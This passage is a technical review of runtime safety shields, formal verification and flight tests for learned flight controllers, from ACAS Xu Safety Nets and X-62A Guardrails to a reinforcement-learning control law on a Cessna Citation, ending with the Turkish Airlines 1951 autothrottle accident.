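The docking problem is the closest to the F-16 throttle because its network was also trained by reinforcement learning. Simulated flights look stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach produced a proof for half the original range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety requirement, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the target.

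They also suspect that frequent control steps make the bounds looser. In a cart-pole balancing problem, the network acts 500 times in 10 seconds, and only CORA produced a proof, after shrinking the starting range to 40 percent of its width in each variable. The F-16 throttle problem has just two variables, but its network acts 600 times in a flight. The training method also affects how long a check takes. For a robot steering around an obstacle, CORA needed 412 seconds to check a network trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to check one trained on whole sets of states.

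### Collision-avoidance networks and Safety Nets

VerticalCAS is an open-source relative of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that is the best-known aviation case for network verification. ACAS X takes its rules from a table that scores every possible piece of advice in every situation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) puts the original table at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version for horizontal manoeuvres in drones (ACAS Xu) needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table in less space.

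Reluplex proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Those networks became a standard test. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) lists them among the benchmarks of the first competition in 2020, and they were still in use in 2026. Later researchers proved for simplified versions that the aircraft avoid each other when pilots follow the advice. All these proofs covered selected properties and did not show that a network gives the same advice as the table everywhere.

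A Safety Net achieves that by brute force. Christensen and colleagues ran their networks on every entry of the table and stored each input that produced the wrong advice, together with the right advice, in a smaller lookup table. In operation, the system looks there first and uses the network only if it finds nothing. They built one for horizontal advice (HCAS) and one for vertical advice (VCAS):

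| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Inputs the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Approximate number of stored corrections | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The Safety Nets have combined sizes of 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues compare both with the 4 GiB ACAS Xu table, which covers far more situations than these two systems do. A plain array with one byte of advice for each input they checked would be smaller than the Safety Nets, at about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. They estimate that a more compact format would cut the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. The saving may be larger for the full ACAS X tables, but they didn't build those.

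The exhaustive comparison has been counted towards EASA's verification objectives, but it guarantees correct advice only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest grid point. For VCAS, the grid points are 25 feet apart when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and 1,000 feet apart when they are more than 4,000 feet apart vertically. The original table interpolates between its entries, so its advice can differ from the system's between grid points. A Safety Net from 2021 avoided this gap by checking 304,000 continuous boxes of inputs with verification tools, though only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

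Exhaustive computation doesn't suit a throttle law because the law's inputs are continuous. Even rounded to 32-bit numbers, airspeed and engine power have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take 12 million years to try at the 20 microseconds HCAS takes per answer. The law's outputs also can't be checked against a table of right answers, because many throttle positions are acceptable at a given moment and whether one is safe depends on what follows. Engineers could borrow the idea of boxes to build a shield with its safe set worked out in advance, by storing the regions where a closed-loop check fails and handing control to a backup there.

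### Checking a certificate during flight

Another way to avoid following every flight step by step is to find a certificate, a function whose properties guarantee safety. The barrier functions discussed earlier are certificates. For complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network as the certificate, but it may be wrong, so it needs checking too. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tried checking certificates for one satellite approaching another in orbit, a problem with six variables. A conventional tool verified a certificate with two layers of eight neurons in 50 seconds and one with four such layers in 253 seconds. After two hours, it hadn't finished checking one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

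Their proposal is to check the certificate during operation, and only where the satellite might go next. A grid with 100 points per variable has a trillion points in six dimensions, while a single path through it needs about 100. At each control step, the monitor

1. calculates every state the satellite could reach within a set time, given the limits on its thrust;
2. looks for unsafe states among them;
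3. if there are any, finds the nearby boundary of the certificate's safe set and checks whether the certificate's conditions hold there;
4. triggers a backup if they don't.

The monitor needs no access to the controller, only the limits on its commands. In step 3, it can check the boundary one linear piece at a time because a ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons are on.

If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the backup needs h seconds, the guarantee holds only if each check looks 2ε + h seconds ahead and finishes within ε seconds. In the throttle example, the monitor checks ten times a second and the aircraft needs 1.12 seconds to stop losing speed from idle, so each check must look 1.32 seconds ahead. The satellite monitor looked up to 20 seconds ahead and took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within its 100-millisecond cycle. But Henzinger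 and colleagues report average times, and the guarantee depends on the slowest check.

For the certificate that the conventional tool couldn't finish checking, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead, although the passes and warnings reported for 20 seconds add up to only 306. A short horizon gives fewer warnings because it covers less of the flight, and a certificate with errors elsewhere can still be valid along a particular path. But nobody knows before take-off whether a given flight will encounter one of those errors. The aircraft would still need a verified backup, and Henzinger and colleagues caution that it may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving its safe set.

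## Other shielded flight controllers in simulation

Simulated flights can measure how much a shield interferes with the controller, which a proof leaves out. A shield that takes over on every flight may prevent every violation and still be useless. A fair test therefore records how often the aircraft violates its requirement with and without the shield, how often the shield intervenes, and how much performance the aircraft loses. In *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control*, a master's thesis at Embry-Riddle, Zubyk (2026) applies similar measures (safety compliance, mission success and computing overhead) to learned controllers that fly between waypoints in nominal and disturbed conditions. Zubyk describes the outcome as a trade-off between performance and assurance. Other simulation studies often omit one of the measures.

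### Learning when to switch

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the switch between a controller and its backup. In their simulation, a six-rotor drone follows a planned path in random wind inside a geofence, a box of permitted airspace. The backup turns off the rotors and opens a parachute, which ends the mission. Without a shield, the drone leaves the box on about a quarter of flights, so even a perfect switch would have to end about one mission in four.

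The switch learns from a penalty of 1 for leaving the box and a smaller penalty, α, for opening the parachute. It should therefore open the parachute when the chance of leaving the box exceeds roughly α. The simulator has more than 250 variables, but the switch uses only a weighted sum of nine: distances to the edges of the box, speeds, wind, and whether the parachute is already open. Lazarus and colleagues chose this simple form because deep networks are hard to verify, but they left a safety analysis of the whole loop to future work.

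Reinforcement learning explores by trying random actions, which works badly when one of the actions is irreversible. If the switch acts at random on 1 percent of steps and half of those actions open the parachute, it will open on 92 percent of 500-step flights. In the first training attempts it opened on every flight, so the switch had no completed missions to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting from flights recorded with a simpler rule, which opens the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

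For a given share of flights ended by parachute, the trained switch consistently kept more flights inside the box than that rule did. This makes sense because the fixed rule ignores direction, and a drone flying parallel to the edge can safely be closer to it than one flying towards it. The paper gives the results only as curves and omits the number of flights, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

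Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network as the switch. In their hardest single-aircraft scenario, an aircraft follows a leader in three dimensions among buildings and terrain. The untrusted controller aims for a point behind and below the leader. The backup aims for a point directly behind and doesn't accelerate. (In both studies only the switch is learned. The controllers under supervision are conventional.)

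The switch earns a reward of 1 for each step that it leaves the untrusted controller in charge. A collision costs

p = r_max / ( γⁿ (1 − γ) )

where r_max is the largest reward for one step, γ the discount factor and n, in practice, the number of steps in a flight. With their γ of 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485, while the rewards can never add up to more than 200. Even after discounting, a collision on the last step still costs 200. Miller and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward is safe whenever a safe policy exists. Training may not find the best policy, however, so they tested the trained networks and kept one that had been safe in the tests. The theorem doesn't cover that network.

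They compared it with a conventional switch that computes which states the untrusted controller could reach and hands over if any of them is unsafe. Each scenario had 100 randomised runs, and neither switch allowed a collision in any of them:

| Scenario | Untrusted controller in charge, learned switch | Untrusted controller in charge, conventional switch |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65% | 20% |
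| Vehicle following a leader in two dimensions | 57% | 7% |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft in three dimensions | 89% | 48% |
| Four vehicles following a leader | 47% | 54% |

The learned switch intervened much less than the conventional switch in three scenarios and more in the other two. It was also faster, taking about 4 milliseconds per decision for the aircraft, compared with about 190 for the conventional switch. But Miller and colleagues report no runs with the untrusted controller alone, so their results don't show how many collisions either switch prevented.

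### What an intervention costs

The time a shield spends in control is a poor measure of lost performance. Miller and colleagues also trained a switch rewarded for keeping the vehicle close to its assigned position behind the leader. For the aircraft, it left the untrusted controller in charge 60 percent of the time instead of 89 percent, yet the average distance to the nearest aircraft hardly changed (388 against 391). For the car, the untrusted controller's share fell from 65 percent to 6 percent, and the average distance was slightly shorter. Handing over control reduces performance little when the backup does the job almost as well, but a single use of the drone's parachute ends the mission.

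The number of interventions also depends on the type of shield. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested learned controllers that dock a spacecraft in two dimensions. For controllers trained in the same way, a Simplex switch intervened about once per approach and a barrier filter 135 times, mostly with small corrections. About 67 percent of approaches succeeded with either shield. But a badly matched shield can greatly reduce the success rate. In three dimensions, a barrier filter with simulated recoveries intervened on every step and cut the rate from 80 percent to 3 percent.

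Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, tried to remove needless interventions by generating shields as very short programs. Their shield for a simulated quadcopter first calculates a safe command

κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

from the attitude angle η and its rate of change ω. If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield sends κ instead. With η = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, κ is −0.225, so a command of 0.3 passes and a command of 0.5 becomes −0.225. An automated search picks the threshold that minimises unnecessary interventions.

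An older method, VRL, predicts the next state and evaluates a 15-term polynomial to decide whether that state is safe. Across eight control systems, the new shields corrected every unsafe command, while VRL's shields intervened 1.5 times as often, took 2.2 times as long to run and used 3.9 times as much memory. The new quadcopter shield is simpler, but its threshold of 0.59 is the same whether the quadcopter is level or close to its limit, so a safety proof has to cover every command within 0.59 of κ in every state, not just κ itself.

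### Unknown limits and unreliable sensors

Most shields need engineers to specify the limits. Antonakis and Kraïem presented stall protection without a specified stall angle in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, at the EuroGNC conference in May 2026. They trained a neural network on 362 seconds of piloted flight to predict the motion of a simulated aerobatic aircraft. The network's predictions become much more uncertain in unfamiliar conditions, so the system limits this uncertainty. Ten times a second, it predicts the next 4 seconds of flight and adjusts the pilot's aileron, elevator and rudder commands to keep the uncertainty below ten times its average in training.

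The test used four recorded sequences of pilot commands. In the gentle sequence, the protection barely changed the commands, although small differences in speed and attitude built up over time. The other three sequences were attempts to provoke a stall. In these, the angle of attack reached as much as 50 degrees without protection, while the protection kept both the angle of attack and the sideslip within 15 degrees. Because the commands were recorded, the test doesn't show how a pilot would respond to the corrections. The protection's boundary is also only a stand-in for safety, since it marks where training data are scarce. The training flights deliberately included stalls, and with many more of them the network might classify a stall as familiar.

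A shield can also fail because it believes a wrong measurement, as with the faulty airspeed sensor earlier. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, studied a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a simple controller steers it. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline while an attacker makes small changes to the images. At each step, their filter

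1. uses a network verification tool to calculate every position estimate that the unaltered image could have produced, given a limit on the attacker's changes;
2. widens this range by the network's known error;
3. checks whether the steering command is safe for every position in the range;
4. if it isn't, picks the command that is best for the worst position.

In the example flight, the attack steers the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but not with it. Each step takes 32 milliseconds, well within the 100 available. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the images from that flight, and all stayed on the runway. They don't report how often the filter intervened. In a second test, a vehicle located itself by its distances to four landmarks. It sometimes left its permitted area under a filter that treated the position estimate as correct, but never under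 their filter, which accounts for a range of positions.

Their guarantee requires a single steering direction that helps at every position the aircraft might be in near the edge. The equivalent requirement for a throttle could fail at high altitude, where the minimum and maximum speeds are close together. If the airspeed is so uncertain that the aircraft could be near either limit, neither opening nor closing the throttle is safe in both cases.

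### Does a controller come to depend on its shield?

Engineers can also use a shield during training to stop the learner from doing anything dangerous. The learner may then never find out which actions are dangerous, and come to depend on the shield. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers to investigate this, tested each one with the shield on and off, and found that controllers sometimes become dependent.

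In their docking task, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres away and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit falls with distance, from 0.51 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20. The table gives results for the two-dimensional version, with PPO (the training algorithm of the F-16 study) and a Simplex shield that simulates its recoveries. Each figure is an average over ten controllers and 100 approaches per controller:

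| Training | Success, shield on | Success, shield off | Steps over the speed limit, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No shield, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Shield, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |

Training with the shield apparently didn't damage the controllers, even though their rate fell from 92 percent to 34 percent without it. Controllers trained with neither a shield nor a penalty did worse without a shield, at 27 percent. The shielded controllers hadn't learned the speed limit because their reward didn't include it and the shield hid the consequences of exceeding it. Controllers penalized for speeding in training hardly needed a shield.

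Penalising interventions helped less here, possibly because the penalty was so small. The penalty for speeding was at least 0.1 points per step, but the penalty for triggering the shield was only 0.001. These controllers averaged 108 interventions per approach, for a total penalty of about 0.1 points, while docking earned 1 point. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of larger penalties to future work.

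Controllers can also depend on a shield even when their success rate barely drops without it. Controllers trained without a penalty behind a Simplex shield that uses a precomputed safe set docked on 85 percent of approaches with the shield and 83 percent without it, but without it they were speeding on two-thirds of their steps. They must have been speeding with the shield too, since they averaged −22.5 points there and everything except the speeding penalty can account for only about −3. This complicates the study's conclusion that precomputed Simplex shields are the best kind for training. Controllers trained behind this shield with penalties did learn the speed limit. They docked on 89 percent of unshielded approaches, with about one step of speeding. They may have learned the limit from the larger speeding penalty, because the shield let some speeding through.

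The task also matters, because balancing a pendulum was easy enough that most PPO controllers never triggered the shield and did equally well without it. The exceptions were controllers trained on data in which the shield's corrections replaced their own commands. They kept the pendulum up for the full 200 steps with the shield, but for an average of 65 steps without it.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a benefit from training with a shield. Its policies choose each command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits save communication. Removing the shield and its penalty shortened a simulated quadrotor's average wait from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds, and the quadrotor's state also strayed further. According to the paper, the policy can use the safety floor that the shield provides in operation, so its dependence on the shield is deliberate. The experiment removed the shield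 and the penalty together, so it doesn't separate their effects. In another variant, with a fixed wait, the shield overrode the pendulum policy on 81 percent of steps, so a conventional control law supplied most of the commands.

A controller's dependence on its shield matters even if the shield is always on in flight, because it removes a layer of protection. Suppose a shield fails on one flight in 1,000, and a controller alone would break its requirement on one flight in 100. If the two failures are independent, a violation occurs on one flight in 100,000. If the controller nearly always needs its shield, the rate is close to one in 1,000. The F-16 policy trained without a shield, so it couldn't have learned to rely on one, but its training also didn't penalise breaking a minimum speed.

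### Relative benefits and rare failures

These simulations are good for comparing designs. Lazarus and colleagues tested every switch in the same random winds, so differences in the results come from the switches. The absolute failure rates are much less informative, and they don't predict how often such failures would happen to aircraft in service. Lazarus and colleagues set the wind so that the unshielded drone would leave its box on a quarter of flights, and Rober and colleagues designed their attack to push the aircraft off the runway.

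A result of no failures also leaves room for a substantial failure rate. These are the upper ends of the exact 95 percent intervals:

| Test with the shield on | Failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Antonakis and Kraïem, attempts to provoke a stall | 0 of 3 | 71% |
| Miller and colleagues, aircraft in three dimensions | 0 of 100 | 3.6% |
| Rober and colleagues, simulated taxi paths | 0 of 100,000 | 0.004% |

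The last row overstates the evidence, because all the paths belong to one flight under one attack. Even if they were separate one-minute flights, they would total about 1,700 hours, far short of the three billion that aviation's standard would require.

More runs would lower these limits, but only for failures that the simulator can produce. In the drone simulator that Lazarus and colleagues used, the open parachute adds drag only in the vertical direction, so their runs could never show the wind catching the canopy and carrying the drone out of its box.

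## Flight tests

Flight tests can expose failures that a simulator does not model. Researchers have flown both shields and learned controllers, though mostly in separate experiments. Singletary and colleagues tested a shield on an F-16, where it supervised a human pilot. A reinforcement-learning control law has flown on a Cessna Citation business jet, but it did not control the throttle.

### Guardrails on the X-62A

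Singletary and colleagues' shield, Guardrails, uses the backup-set method with blending described earlier. They tested it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test experimental control software. Over five flights, they completed 14 test points, which are planned trials under set conditions. They designed Guardrails to supervise both human and AI pilots, and the X-62A can fly under an AI pilot, but these tests did not use a learned controller.

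Guardrails didn't control speed either, so Singletary and colleagues left the airspeed equation out of its prediction model. Guardrails commanded only roll rate and load factor, which other software on the aircraft turned into movements of the control surfaces. The model tracked eight variables (three angles, three position coordinates, roll rate and load factor). It also ignored wind and fixed the angle of attack at zero, so it couldn't predict a stall or a loss of speed in a hard turn.

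In each kind of test, the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits:

| Limits in force | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Stayed inside |
| Geofence | Flew straight at the boundary, then tried to roll towards it | Stayed inside |
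| Geofence and altitude floor | Descended towards both at once | Stayed inside until the pilot took over |
| Geofence, altitude and load factor | Challenged the limits repeatedly, in one case for 10 minutes | Geofence and altitude limits held, with slight load-factor overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes and write that Guardrails satisfied its constraints in every test. Strictly speaking, the load factor exceeded its limits several times, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. Guardrails enforced this limit by capping the commanded load factor, without making a prediction, because overshoots were impossible in its model. The load-factor tests are therefore no evidence for or against the backup-set method. A cap slightly below the limit would probably have prevented the violations.

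The geofence tests are more informative because the shield has to start turning long before it reaches the boundary. Its backup is a level turn through 180 degrees, with a radius of

R = V² / (g tan φ)

where φ is the bank angle. At an illustrative 700 ft/s and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 8,800 feet. If the aircraft flew 10 percent faster, the turn would need about 1,800 feet more. A prediction without an airspeed equation can't anticipate such a change, although repeating the prediction with the latest measured airspeed would limit the error.

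In the first geofence test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary. The backup had nearly full control throughout, and the aircraft kept flying parallel to the boundary. In the altitude test, the pilot had partial control at all times. One of the combined tests ended when the pilot took over after about 140 seconds. Singletary and colleagues give no reason, so the takeover may have been planned or a reaction to something the pilot disliked.

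One limitation they list is that the shield stepped in relatively far from the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary. Near the end of the paper, they also mention that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, which is more important for a throttle controller. They suggest that limits on angle of attack and pitch might help, but they don't give the size or cause of the speed losses.

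Hard turns probably contributed. In one test the aircraft banked to 75 degrees. Holding altitude at that angle takes a load factor of 3.9, just inside the 4 g limit, and nearly doubles the stall speed. At a given airspeed, the drag from producing lift grows about fifteenfold. An aircraft could therefore obey the geofence, altitude and load-factor limits while losing too much speed. A minimum speed added to the same shield would sometimes conflict with the other limits, because when full thrust can't maintain that speed, the aircraft has to descend or turn less sharply.

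### Learned air-combat agents

The X-62A first flew under learned controllers in December 2022, nearly two years before the Guardrails tests. The software came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme went from simulated dogfights to a real F-16 in less than three years.

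AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December. Trimble, in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, reported that four companies flew algorithms over 17 hours. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one ACE team, from the Air Force and MIT, trained a controller for live flight in only six months. The controller used a liquid time-constant network, a neural network whose response speed changes with its inputs. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023, and the programme included mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

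It is less clear whether the agents moved the throttle. DARPA describes algorithms "controlling an actual F-16 in flight" but doesn't specify which controls they used. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation of the X-62A in which a neural network held altitude, heading and speed. The simulated aircraft accepted commands for throttle lever angle, roll rate and load factor, which a barrier-function shield changed to avoid another aircraft. This is close to a shielded learned throttle, but the simulation doesn't establish what the agents commanded in flight.

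Machine learning had long been off limits because of "high risk and lack of independent control", according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Safety pilots protected the real aircraft, the X-62A, and could disengage the software without relying on it. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights.

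The aircraft also has a safety trip system. An official quoted by AFRL said its design let the team update an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours.

The programme published little about how well the agents flew. Two officials told Defense News that the agents had performed well but declined to say how often they beat the human pilot. They said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, quoted the test team as finding no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". For a controller trained in a simulator, the size of those differences would be more useful to know than the number of dogfights won.

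The setting was also easier than real combat in some respects. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, the X-62A didn't integrate real-world sensors, and its missions didn't include non-cooperative adversaries. An agent that receives good data about a cooperative opponent doesn't face the kind of sensor error that can defeat a shield. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that when Lockheed Martin later tested missile-evasion software on the aircraft, test pilots were again on board to disengage the software if necessary.

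### A control law that learns in flight

Neural networks were adapted during flight before these agents existed. NASA flew such controllers on a crewed aircraft between 2006 and 2008, with mixed results. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that, with faulty control surfaces, the effects ranged from a slight improvement in pitch response to occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and reinforce each other. A pilot who has learned how an aircraft responds may misjudge its response when the controller changes.

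The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology later tested a reinforcement-learning law on a Cessna Citation II. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, explain that it started every trial with no knowledge of the aircraft. They chose a method with few parameters that engineers can interpret, so it contains no neural network. Instead, it learns a local linear model,

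Δx_(t+1) = F Δx_t + G Δu_t

where Δx is the change in the aircraft's motion over one time step, Δu is the change in the control surfaces, and F and G are tables of numbers to be learned. The law works in three stages:

1. For 20 to 25 seconds it moves a control surface in a set pattern and fits F and G to the response.
2. It uses the model and its tracking errors to estimate the future cost of each state, with a quadratic formula.
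3. It chooses surface movements that reduce this cost while following automatically generated commands for pitch rate or roll rate.

In any manoeuvre, the law controlled either pitch, using the elevator, or roll, using the ailerons and rudder. It never commanded the throttle. The Citation has no autothrottle, so the pilots adjusted airspeed by hand.

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, list 36 trials, 7 of which they mark as failures. At first they ran the stages in sequence and froze the learned values after each one. From partway through the August 2023 campaign, they let the law keep learning throughout:

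| Trials | Learning | Number | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 and early August 2023 | In sequence | 10 | 5 |
| Rest of August 2023 | Continuous | 11 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 15 | 2 |

In two of the early failures, some of the learned values had the wrong sign. Suppose one degree of elevator lowers the pitch rate by 2 degrees per second, but the law has learned that it raises it by 2. To gain 1 degree per second, the law moves the elevator by half a degree. The pitch rate then falls by 1, which doubles the error. Freezing the values now would keep the wrong sign for the rest of the trial. Continuous learning can correct it, and results improved after the team switched to it. But the team had also gained experience and changed other settings by then, so continuous learning may not account for all of the improvement.

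The pilots twice extended the flaps to 40 degrees and retracted them while the law was controlling the aircraft, and these were the two December failures. The law handled all three attempts that stopped at 15 degrees, and one extension and retraction of the landing gear. Konatala and colleagues still mark adaptability to such changes as validated. The pass mark is also loose, since it means only that the response matched the design specifications, and some of the passes have oscillatory responses.

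They hadn't verified 4 of their 15 requirements, the ones covering turbulence and wind, engine failure, handling qualities, and the accuracy and speed of the response. They also couldn't run a planned simulation with flight hardware in the loop, because they had no version of the aircraft model they could connect to it. They did search in simulation for the combination of modelling errors that made tracking worst, and retuned the control law for that case.

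The flight tests covered a narrow range of speeds, from 91 to 106 metres per second. The law's state didn't include airspeed, although the force from a control surface grows with the square of airspeed and rises by about 53 percent between 85 and 105 metres per second. In simulations at these two speeds and one in between, the law tracked worse at lower speeds. The team then adjusted the penalty on tracking errors according to the measured dynamic pressure (½ρV²), but warned that the law can't handle large changes in speed or altitude. A learned throttle on the same aircraft would change the conditions in which this law has to work, so passing separate tests wouldn't show that the two work well together.

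*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) had also described a neural controller for a Citation. In simulation, the controller moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder, but again not the throttle. The work assumed ideal sensors, and the controller had not yet been tested in flight.

### Small aircraft and Shield AI's tests

Some flight tests have used small drones, where failure costs less. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports field experiments with deep reinforcement learning on fixed-wing drones. The task was to control the aircraft's orientation, which is a different problem from holding an airspeed. Singletary and colleagues also tried their shield on a quadrotor before moving to the F-16. The shield stopped the quadrotor from over 100 kilometres per hour without letting it cross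 a geofence, but here too a human pilot gave the commands.

Shield AI, a US defence company, has tested a shield together with autonomy software. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, gives the company's own account. The shield sits between Hivemind, Shield AI's mission software, and the aircraft's flight controls. It has several monitors, each for a different hazard, and takes over when a command would put the aircraft in danger. Logan describes three tests in 2025:

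- In June, a Cessna 170 carried the ground-collision monitor, which issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain.
- In August, Hivemind steered a remote-controlled Believer aircraft towards simulated terrain, and the shield intervened to prevent the impact.
- In November, a Bearhawk 5 flew four encounters with other air traffic. In a further test, with traffic to its right and terrain to avoid, it turned left and climbed.

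The August test was the only one in which the shield clearly overrode autonomy software. Hivemind's plans in that test included speed, heading and altitude, and it passed its instructions to a separate autopilot, which makes it more like a source of setpoints than a throttle controller. Logan doesn't say which parts of Hivemind were learned, how many runs the team made, how close the aircraft came to the simulated terrain, or whether any run failed. The account shows that the company got the components to work together in flight, but it doesn't give enough information to estimate how reliable they are.

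### How much a few flights can establish

A single flight can show that a model is wrong. The X-62A's load factor overshot in a case where the model had ruled out an overshoot, and the Citation trials showed that one learning method could get the direction of a control backwards. Flights can also show that software keeps up with real sensors and actuators. The Citation's flight computer ran its basic cycle 1,000 times a second.

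Success is much weaker evidence. If all 14 Guardrails test points count as successes, the true failure rate under the same conditions could be as high as 23 percent, by the exact 95 percent interval. For 21 X-62A flights in which no pilot had to take over from the agents, the upper limit is 16 percent. A fault that occurs on one flight in 100 would have an 81 percent chance of not appearing in 21 flights. Even if nothing went wrong in the 17 hours flown in December 2022, the true rate could be as high as about one failure every six hours. These calculations treat the flights as independent, which is optimistic because they share an aircraft, a test range and a small group of pilots.

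Safety pilots complicate the count further. If a pilot takes over early, the test can't show whether the shield would have prevented the violation. Even when no pilot takes over, the result depends partly on how much odd behaviour the pilots were willing to accept. They could wait in the Guardrails tests because the altitude "floor" was an imaginary line thousands of feet above the ground. An uncrewed aircraft, or an airliner whose crew isn't watching for a failure, would have to rely on the shield without a safety pilot as backup.

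## Service experience with automatic throttles and protection systems

On 25 February 2009, the autothrottle on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, closed the throttles too early on the approach to Amsterdam. A safety pilot was in the cockpit but did not catch the speed problem in time, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing nine people. This accident and others show how automatic functions fail in service, while the F-16's ground collision avoidance system shows one working. Engineers wrote the rules of all these systems by hand, so their record can guide the design of a shield but does not show how reliable a neural network would be.

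### A wrong height marked as valid

The 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal. The autothrottle normally used the left one, while the autopilot in use on the accident flight used the right one. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet during the approach and marked it as valid. The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter only if the left one had reported a fault.

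Just before touchdown, a 737's autothrottle enters a landing mode called "retard flare", which closes the throttles. It does so when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are beyond 12.5 degrees, a speed mode is active and the aircraft is not climbing to, descending to or holding a selected altitude. On flight 1951, all these conditions were met at 2,000 feet:

| Local time | Height (ft) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
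|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 | 175 | The aircraft lines up with the runway, above the normal descent path |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | The crew starts the descent, and the autothrottle enters landing mode |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft reaches the normal descent path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew selects landing flaps, then a speed of 144 knots |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The airspeed falls through the selected value |
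| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | The stall warning starts |
| 10:25:56 | 350 | Stalled | The crew opens the throttles fully |
| 10:26:02 | 0 | | The flight recorder stops |

For most of the descent, the crew expected closed throttles because the aircraft had to lose both height and speed. Once it should have settled at 144 knots, they had to notice that the throttles had not opened, but by then they were busy with the landing checklist. The safety pilot had mentioned the altimeter fault a minute earlier, but he was passing a message to the cabin crew as the speed fell. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path, which slowed the aircraft further. It lost 37 knots in 24 seconds, or 2.6 ft/s each second, close to the 3 ft/s assumed for an idling engine in the earlier shield examples.

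The first officer probably reacted to the stall warning within a second by pushing the throttles forward. The push stopped halfway when the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still in landing mode, closed the throttles again for seven seconds. After the crew opened them, the engines needed almost four seconds to reach full thrust, which left about two seconds before impact. Simulator tests showed that applying full throttle immediately at the stall warning would have saved the aircraft.

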